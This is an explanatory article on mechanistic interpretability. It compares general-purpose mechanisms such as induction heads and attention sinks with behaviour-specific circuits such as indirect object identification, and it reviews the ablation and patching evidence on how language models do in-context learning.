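# General-purpose mechanisms and behaviour-specific circuits as targets for interpreting language models

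## What is being compared: reusable mechanisms and circuits for single behaviours

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internals of a trained neural network to work out what it computes. Today they mostly study language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Even a small language model has far more parts than anyone can study one by one, so researchers have to pick a target. Some pick a building-block mechanism, which is a component or small group of components that does the same job across many tasks and texts. Others start from a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, and look for the behaviour-specific circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce that behaviour on those prompts.

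### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most circuit research describes them using the vocabulary of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model carries a running vector called the residual stream, which is several hundred numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as a vector that represents the token. Each layer then reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of everything written so far, which is why researchers can speak of a single part's contribution. What layer 2 writes is still there for layer 9 to read unless a layer in between cancels it.

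A layer has two blocks. The attention block holds several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two operations. The QK part ("query" and "key") compares the current position with each earlier one and produces the attention weights, which sum to one and settle where the head looks. The OV part ("output" and "value") settles what the head writes, given where it looks. For a head at position i, with x_j the residual stream at position j:

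output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j

Here A_ij is the attention weight from i to j, which comes from the QK part, and W_OV is a fixed matrix.

The other block is the MLP, a feed-forward network that handles each position separately. Each MLP neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and writes back a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response. MLPs have been much harder to interpret than attention heads, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis. Much of what researchers know about circuits is about attention.

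After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, that token is about twenty times as probable.

### How researchers test what a part does

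Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over a reference set of prompts, to see what changes. The average is often better, since later parts of the model may rely on the component's typical output as a constant. Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it had on another prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. If the answer changes, the component carried information that the answer depends on. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working.

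Self-repair complicates all of these, because later components can make up for one that a researcher has removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how one attention layer compensates when another is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair head by head in Pythia-1B, an open research model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers show it, though a small loss remains. So a weak effect under ablation does not prove that a component was doing nothing.

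*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool developed at the AI company Anthropic, the attribution graph. For a single prompt, the graph maps which internal features influenced other features and the output. A feature here is a pattern that a helper network has learned to pick out of the MLP layers. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph traces what information moved between positions but does not show why the heads attended where they did.

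### The standard circuit: indirect object identification

The best-known behaviour-specific circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit gap of 3.56.

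A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that carry out these steps in roughly that order.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two other types of head together provide the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, and induction heads at the second "John" use this copied information to find that word.

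At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and read this signal. Their output feeds into the QK part of the name movers, which then attend less to "John". The signal carries both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more.

The three name movers also act at "to". They copy whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit for "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues fed a thousand names through the OV part of each. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

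Two negative name movers instead lower the model's score for the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model avoid high loss when it makes a mistake. Later work linked one of these heads to a more general function, copy suppression.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues count each head at each token position separately, which brings the share down to 1.1%. With every other head ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the logit gap. If the model works by detecting duplicates, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names in a sentence should cause errors. The model does favour the wrong name 23% of the time in such sentences, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of only "John" does no harm.

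Wang and colleagues identified several gaps in their own account. When they knocked out all three name movers together, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the full explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* found compensation in models trained without it. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences as large as 87% of the original logit gap. Their explanation also covers only attention. GPT-2 Small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and they did not work out what those MLPs contribute.

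IOI remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with existing work on circuits.

### Three senses of "general"

People who call a mechanism general may mean that the same part works across the inputs of one task, across different tasks, or across independently trained models. Evidence for one of these claims is often wrongly treated as evidence for another.

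A part of a model can recur across the inputs of one task without recurring across tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, collected for each task the MLP neurons that ranked as important in at least half of the examples. Ablating a task's own set damaged performance on that task far more than ablating any other task's set. When they repeated the experiment with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the components that recurred across examples mostly recurred across tasks too. How general a circuit looks therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the model.

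A mechanism can also contribute to many behaviours but to few examples of each. An induction head, for instance, finds a match only where the text repeats itself, so it could contribute to translation, programming and storytelling but play no part in most examples of any of them.

A mechanism can recur across a broad range of models and still do a rather narrow job. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" in models from three families, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

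A part can matter a great deal in one model and have no close counterpart in the next. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small architectures many times from different random starting points and found each head's best match in the other copies. A score of 1 means identical attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the heads without a good match had more influence than their neighbours, so a head's importance does not guarantee that it will recur. However, the score compares only where heads attend, not what they write, and the largest model had 124 million parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found more consistency at a larger scale of structure. Across several training runs of a small model, the large-scale structure came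 out much the same, including the way second-layer heads respond to induction patterns. These findings can both be true if a mechanism reliably forms but the division of labour among individual heads varies.

### The leverage argument and its opposite

The case for studying general parts rests on leverage, and it needs more premises than its supporters usually state:

1. A small number of parts do work in a large share of a model's predictions.
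2. Each of these parts does the same job wherever it works.
3. Knowing that job tells us something worth knowing about the behaviours it contributes to.

If all three hold, a researcher who explains one part has partly explained every behaviour that uses it, and doesn't need to explain that part again for each behaviour.

An early version of this comparison appears in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that recognise images. It borrows the term "circuit motif" from biology, where understanding one recurring pattern gives researchers "leverage on all graphs where it occurs". Olah and colleagues thought motifs might in the long run matter more than individual circuits. People who repeat this often leave out two qualifications. A motif is an abstract pattern that quite different neurons can implement in different places, so a researcher who knows the motif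 knows what to look for but still has to find each instance. Olah and colleagues also expected the study of motifs to go better once researchers understood many individual circuits well.

The second premise is already doubtful in the IOI circuit. Induction heads are known for predicting that a sequence will continue as it did before. In IOI, their output instead points to the position of a name, which Wang and colleagues did not expect and could not fully explain. Ameisen and colleagues go further, saying that large components play many unrelated roles across a model's data, which is why they work with finer-grained features.

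As for the third premise, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers of Llama and Qwen models, that every task seems to need. Ablating them causes failures unlike ordinary wrong answers. On one set of programming exercises, the ablated model answered every question with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. These heads are very general, but the finding explains very little about how a model solves a programming exercise.

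The case against focusing on general mechanisms starts from the possibility that a model handles each task in its own way, with general parts supplying only background services. One could then understand every general part and still not know why the model does any particular thing people care about. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes this as the "most pessimistic case", but presents it as a problem for circuits, because if every task has its own machinery, having a circuit for each one is no more useful than having the full model. Collecting circuits would then fail as a way to understand the whole model, but a researcher could still trace the circuit for one dangerous behaviour, which studying only the general parts would not explain. Merullo and colleagues were more hopeful, having found a 78% overlap between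 the important heads for IOI and those for a question about coloured objects.

An interest in general mechanisms can be a reason to study narrow circuits, so the two kinds of target are not simply rivals. Gould and colleagues point out that if common representations form across models and tasks, studying small models and narrow tasks may be the best way to learn about large models. If they don't, researchers should focus on methods that work directly on large models. Wang and colleagues defend their own work in similar terms, comparing IOI to the model organisms of biology.

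Whether a general part or a narrow circuit seems more important depends on what counts as success. In an invented example, a general part helps on 30% of tokens and lowers the model's loss (its surprise at the token that actually came next) by 0.01 each time. A narrow circuit fully explains a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and without it the loss on that token would be 5 higher. Over a million tokens, the general part lowers total loss by 300,000 × 0.01 = 3,000 and the circuit lowers it by 10 × 5 = 50, a sixtyfold difference. But suppose the rare behaviour is writing a password into a public log file. The general part would be active on perhaps three of those ten tokens and would account for 0.01 of loss on each, while the circuit accounts for 5. Someone who ranked parts by their average effect on ordinary text would put the general part near the top and might never reach the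 circuit.

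## Induction heads: copying from earlier context

Induction heads are the best-known building-block mechanism, and researchers have made larger claims for them than for almost any other. When a text repeats something, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic worked out how these heads operate in two-layer models that have attention but no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. If the proposal were right, one simple mechanism would explain much of what makes language models useful, so the proposal is a good test of the leverage argument.

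### The algorithm on a short string

If a model splits "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", then after reading "The waxwing sang. The w" it has to predict what follows the last "w". Two attention heads in different layers can do this together.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. Its QK part uses position to put most of the attention on the token one step back. Its OV part copies that token's identity into the residual stream, so each position then holds information about the token before it.

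| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none |
| 2 | w | came after "The" |
| 3 | ax | came after "w" |
| 4 | wing | came after "ax" |
| 5 | sang | came after "wing" |
| 6 | . | came after "sang" |
| 7 | The | came after "." |
| 8 | w | came after "The" |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 8, its QK part forms a query from the current token, "w", and compares it with keys formed from the marks. Only the mark at position 3 matches, so the head attends there. Its OV part then copies the token at position 3, "ax", by raising that token's logit. If the text continues with "ax", the same steps at position 9 lead to position 4 and "wing", so the two heads can repeat a passage of any length.

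In symbols, write e(t) for the vector of token t, t_j for the token at position j, and W_prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. After the earlier layer, the residual stream at position j contains roughly e(t_j) + W_prev · e(t_{j−1}). The induction head's attention score from position i to position j then includes this term:

e(t_i)ᵀ · W_QK · W_prev · e(t_{j−1})

W_QK combines the induction head's query and key matrices. The head attends to the right position if the term is large when t_i and t_{j−1} are the same token and small when they differ. The induction head's key reads what another head wrote, which researchers call K-composition. The token at position j doesn't affect where the head attends, only what its OV part writes, which is W_OV · e(t_j).

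An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this because the marks have to be in the residual stream before the induction head can read them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the token to be copied and the last token in the text share no information at the start. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another way to connect them in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

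The algorithm doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it should work on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown twice. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Many later papers measure only prefix matching, which can mislead because, in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they find. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a search for the training examples that produce induction heads, also reports worse results with a score based on the QK part alone.

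Heads with strong prefix matching are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models, and the best head in each scored at least 0.87 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. However, ablating the MLP in the same layer damaged copying about as much as ablating the best head, or more. In models with MLPs, the two-head explanation is therefore incomplete even for copying.

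### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text from its average loss on the 500th. The more the extra context helps, the lower the result. Most later work flips the sign, so that higher is better, and calls the measure the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues applied it to 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, saving copies of each during training.

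In every model with more than one layer, the improvement jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A nat is a unit of loss, and a gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no such jump.

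Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture, because two things that appear together may share a cause. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the previous token's key into the current token's key. This replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer can implement induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

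The ablations are the best evidence, but they cover only small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from attention-only models with up to six layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They considered the same experiment only suggestive in small models with MLPs, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and only about 15 saved copies of each, too few to track a sudden change closely. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones. They also thought it plausible that the sudden change happens when a model first learns to chain heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful combinations at the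 same time.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that met the strict definition on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model processed a translated sentence. Another handled lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. From such cases, they proposed a "fuzzy" form of induction, which finds something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it. Their hypothesis about large models was always about this broader form, although many people who cite the paper have the literal one in mind.

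In their results, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score after the jump. Large models are far better at picking up a new task from a few examples, so in hindsight the score probably didn't measure that ability.

### Function-vector heads

In few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Literal induction cannot supply "Cairo" because the word does not appear in the prompt.

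In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues described a different kind of head that seems to matter here. Later papers, including *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), use their method to find these heads. A researcher runs the model on many correct prompts for one task and records each head's average output. The researcher then shuffles the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replaces one head's output with its recorded average. If the correct answer becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task. The heads that raise this probability most are called function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs is called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task without any examples.

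*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports results for Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, on abstract patterns such as ABA, where the last item repeats the first. Without examples, the model got 1% of ABA prompts right. Adding the function vector raised accuracy to 86%. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.5%, so the improvement was not a general effect of disturbing the model.

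### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on prefix matching, and a function-vector score. They then ablated the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average. To test few-shot learning, they gave the models ten examples and a new question on each of 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads.

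The two kinds of head were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of the heads in its model. Removing the best induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry task information.

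When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by score alone, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

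This is strong evidence that large models do not need heads that only do induction to learn from examples. It is weaker evidence about the induction algorithm itself, because the spared heads include those that score highly on both measures, and these might contribute to few-shot tasks by matching and copying.

The result reversed when measured by token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although this gap shrank in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that their answer differed from the earlier one mainly because of the choice of metric.

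Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three newly trained models of about 3 billion parameters. One was a standard model, one was "grown" from four layers by copying blocks of layers during training, and one was "looped", meaning it applied one block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. But on both measures, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard model did. How much a model relies on induction heads seems to vary with architecture, even between models trained on the same data.

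### Why the metric changed the answer

The token-loss difference averages over ordinary text, which is full of repetition. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in their training data by finding an earlier copy of the current token and repeating what followed. Suppose the extra context between token 50 and token 500 makes copying possible for a third of tokens, which lowers their loss by 1.25 nats, and doesn't change the loss on the rest. The average improvement would then be about 0.4 nats, the figure that Olsson and colleagues reported, even if the model couldn't learn any task from examples.

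The token-loss difference also cancels out any benefit that a head provides equally at token 50 and token 500, however large. Kapl and colleagues measured how much ablating heads harmed predictions at each position in the text. The harm from ablating function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the harm from ablating induction heads kept growing. In their standard model, function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens, but the token-loss difference made induction heads look more important because it measures how much the harm grows between the two positions.

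Şahin and colleagues tested the link between copying and few-shot learning by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that induction could have predicted, so copying did not reduce its training loss. They call this method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

Hapax training largely suppressed copying: by the end, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever passed a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the sudden jump never happened. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model that skipped the same number of tokens at random. Early in training, it copied almost as well as the ordinary model, so training on less text does not explain the difference.

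The Hapax model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that call for an answer from outside the prompt, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some of these tasks, an example in the prompt happens to have the same answer as the question, so a model can score by copying it. With such examples removed, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. But the Hapax model's token-loss difference got worse during training. On tokens that copying could not predict, the two models did not differ significantly on this metric.

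These accuracies are low, as expected from small models, and most of the results come from a single training run per method, although runs with other seeds and two larger models showed similar trends. Şahin and colleagues also did not remove induction completely. Their experiment does show that, at this scale, few-shot learning can develop without strong induction heads suddenly appearing first.

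Copying still improves prediction a lot. After 5,000 training steps, the Hapax model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. That gap probably overstates the value of induction, since the Hapax model had an incentive to avoid repetition. Repeating an earlier pair was, by construction, always wrong on the tokens that counted towards its loss. Six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the score of the token they found.

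### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads, which carry task information, appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that shifted from function-vector to induction behaviour.

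They conjectured two explanations. Induction may be an easy solution that gives a model a start on in-context learning until a better one replaces it. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with another mechanism, and its induction score falls because it spreads its attention over more tasks. The ablations count against the second explanation, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt few-shot accuracy.

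The strong form of the stepping-stone idea, that function-vector heads must start as induction heads, has since become harder to defend. Şahin and colleagues report that function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for its few-shot accuracy. In ordinary training, induction heads may often become function-vector heads because they already exist and attend to useful places, without being necessary. A weaker version of the idea remains possible because some prefix matching persisted under Hapax.

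### Induction over concepts

In the waxwing example, the induction head copies "ax" and then copies "wing" in a separate step. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy the whole word at once. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a random sequence followed by a multi-token word, and then repeated the sequence. At the last token before the word was due to reappear, they patched each head's output into a prompt that had never contained the word, and checked whether the word's second token became more likely at the following position. A head that copies one token at a time should affect only the next token, so a head that also makes the one after it more likely is probably copying the whole word.

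Concept induction heads exist, and few of them are also strong token-copying heads. When "waxwing" is about to be repeated, a token induction head attends to the first token of the earlier "waxwing", while a concept induction head tends to attend to the last token, where models usually store the meaning of a whole word.

In Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues found that ablating concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Ablating token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but not its ability to translate. The model could still copy real English words after either ablation, because either kind of head is enough for this. With 32 token heads removed, models asked to copy a passage began to paraphrase it, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

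The concept heads appear to carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and patched them into one that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Patching function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but not the meaning of the word. So in translation, the concept heads supply the content and the function-vector heads supply the task, though the two groups overlap. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

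Researchers have also found induction-like behaviour over other kinds of content. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, so that 1 + 1 = 3. Some heads pick up the "add one" step from the examples and write it at the next equals sign, and the paper found similar heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector scores and scores for "symbolic induction", which continues a pattern such as ABA whatever A and B are. Its own test of whether these are the same thing had mixed results. With the function vector added, ablating the symbolic induction heads had no effect on the ABB pattern but cut accuracy on ABA from 86% to 65%.

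### What survives of the original claim

The claim that literal induction heads are the main source of in-context learning still holds for small attention-only models. In larger models, these heads account for much of the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens, mainly because text is repetitive. They do not explain few-shot learning in models with more than a billion parameters, at least in the standard architectures that researchers have tested.

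The fuzzy version of the hypothesis has held up better but become harder to test. Concept heads and "add one" heads resemble what Olsson and colleagues predicted, but they are different heads carrying different content, and researchers had to find each kind with its own experiment. If every head that looks back for something relevant and brings it forward counts as an induction head, the hypothesis covers most of what attention can do and rules out very little. The template of matching and copying is useful, but like any circuit motif, it doesn't specify which features the QK part matches or what the OV part writes, and those details determine what the model does.

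## Attention sinks and massive activations

An induction head finds something to copy only where a text repeats itself, but its attention weights must sum to one at every token, so it must still attend to some token when nothing matches. In most language models, much of this attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call a token that draws attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that a standard 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over its layers, and 83% in one layer.

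Sink tokens usually have massive activations as well, meaning that a few channels (fixed positions in the residual stream vector) hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Attention sinks and massive activations occur in almost every run of a standard model, so they satisfy the first premise of the leverage argument better than induction heads do.

### Why softmax encourages sinks

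Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a head must always attend to something. Suppose a head can attend to the first token and three others, A, B and C, and would copy one number from each: 0.1 from the first token, 4 from A, −2 from B and 7 from C.

| Situation | Scores (first, A, B, C) | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, no sink | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 2.28 |
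| Nothing relevant, sink | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.993 on the first token | 0.12 |
| C is relevant, sink | 6, 0, 0, 10 | 0.982 on C | 6.88 |

A sink lets the head write almost nothing into the residual stream until a token scores higher than the sink, instead of writing an average of irrelevant tokens. This works only if the head copies very little from the sink token. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) report unusually small value vectors at sink tokens in their own models and note that several earlier papers found the same.

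*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves an exact version of this for an artificial sink, which has a learned score b but belongs to no token and contributes nothing. Adding it to the softmax is the same as multiplying the head's ordinary output by a gate:

g = σ(log Σ_j exp(s_j) − b)

Here s_j is the score of token j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With b = 6 and three scores of 0, the gate is 0.007. If one score rises to 10, the gate increases to 0.98.

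Softmax attention needs a sink to solve some tasks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which attention should act only at a trigger token. A one-layer softmax model that solves it must form a sink at every non-trigger position, and a deeper one must form at least one sink. ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of zero, can solve the task without a sink. The theorem covers an artificial task, but it isolates softmax as the cause of the sinks there.

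### How a model builds a sink

Softmax explains why a sink is useful, but not how almost any token becomes one when it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. These models, like most current ones, normalize the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block uses it. The usual method, RMSNorm, rescales each vector to a standard length, so the block receives the vector's direction but not its size.

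1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes its vector towards one particular direction. Sun and colleagues tried every item in the vocabulary in first position, and in each of seven models more than 98% of them developed massive activations. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks are the main exceptions, because early heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, which has a similar effect to being first.

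2. An early feed-forward block amplifies vectors that point in this direction. It is in the second of 32 layers in Llama 2 7B and the seventh of 36 in Qwen3 8B. If h is the normalized input and s the trigger direction, the output in channel k is roughly λ_k · (s · h)². The constant λ_k is very large for only a few channels. Because these channels share almost the same s, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

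3. The large values stay in the residual stream, since what later blocks add to these channels is a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks write values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

4. In between, normalization turns the token into a nearly constant vector. Take 4,096 channels, with 1,000 in two of them and about 1 in the rest. The vector's length is about 1,416, and RMSNorm divides by that and multiplies by √4096 = 64. The two large values become about 45 and the others about 0.05. In an ordinary token with about 1 in every channel, they would have stayed at about 1. Whatever distinguished this token from others has shrunk by a factor of 22.

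5. Each head computes the token's key from this vector, so the key hardly changes between prompts. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens align better with this key than with ordinary keys, and those heads use the token as a sink. In other heads they don't, and attention follows the content of the text.

### A single controlling channel

The formula in step 2 assumes that SiLU, a function inside the feed-forward block, barely changes its input. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption at the first token in six models and found that it roughly held in only one. The cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Sun and colleagues derived the formula for Llama 2 7B and noted that other models differ in the details.

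Mao and colleagues argue that one channel of the block's input controls massive activations, and that in Llama 3.2 1B it is channel 894. In one of their examples, this channel had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while no other channel of that token exceeded 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared in the output if they put the largest value in channel 894, but not if they put it in either of two other channels. They also proved that as the value x in a channel grows, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector, and for channel 894 that vector has the shape of a massive activation. Both accounts therefore involve a square, and they agree if the trigger direction lies mostly along one channel.

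They identified such a channel in all six models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, but tested its effect on sinks only in Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, they overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the token's share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared.

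But the share stayed near 0.89 for any value above −2.5, including zero, which is about this channel's value for ordinary tokens. Something else about the first token must therefore help make it a sink. It is also hard to say how much of a sink remained when the share was 0.46. The first token can attend only to itself, so even if every other token spread its attention evenly, the first token of a ten-token sentence would have a share of 0.29.

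### Whether sinks need massive activations

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, claim that massive activations, rather than softmax, cause sinks. They worked mainly with Qwen3 4B, where massive activations appear in layer 7. From that layer on, they set some channels of the first token to zero before the attention step. This weakened the sink. With 10% of the channels zeroed, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.43 to 64.91, but with every channel zeroed, it fell to 37.89. Their claim fits poorly with their own attention maps, which already show a sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They attribute this early sink to a rigid representation that had formed earlier.

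Sun and colleagues studied the question by training a standard model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, along with variants that each differed from it in one way. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A head counts as having a sink if its average attention to the sink token exceeds a threshold.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
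|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each channel separately, in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
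| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalization removed most or nearly all of the massive activations, but the sinks remained. The DynamicTanh model had more sink heads than the standard one. It still used the first token, though Sun and colleagues did not work out how.

Qiu and colleagues reached the same conclusion after adding a gate to the value vectors, which carry the information that heads copy. The largest activations fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of attention. That share is a third lower than without the gate, so their statement that the gate did not reduce the sink is too strong.

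These findings conflict less than they seem to. A standard trained model relies on massive activations for its sinks, so interfering with those activations weakens the sinks, but a model trained without massive activations forms sinks in another way. Shi and colleagues' own results show how much a model can adapt. When they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B with every channel of the first token masked, its average score recovered from 37.89 to 62.24.

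### Why training makes the values so large

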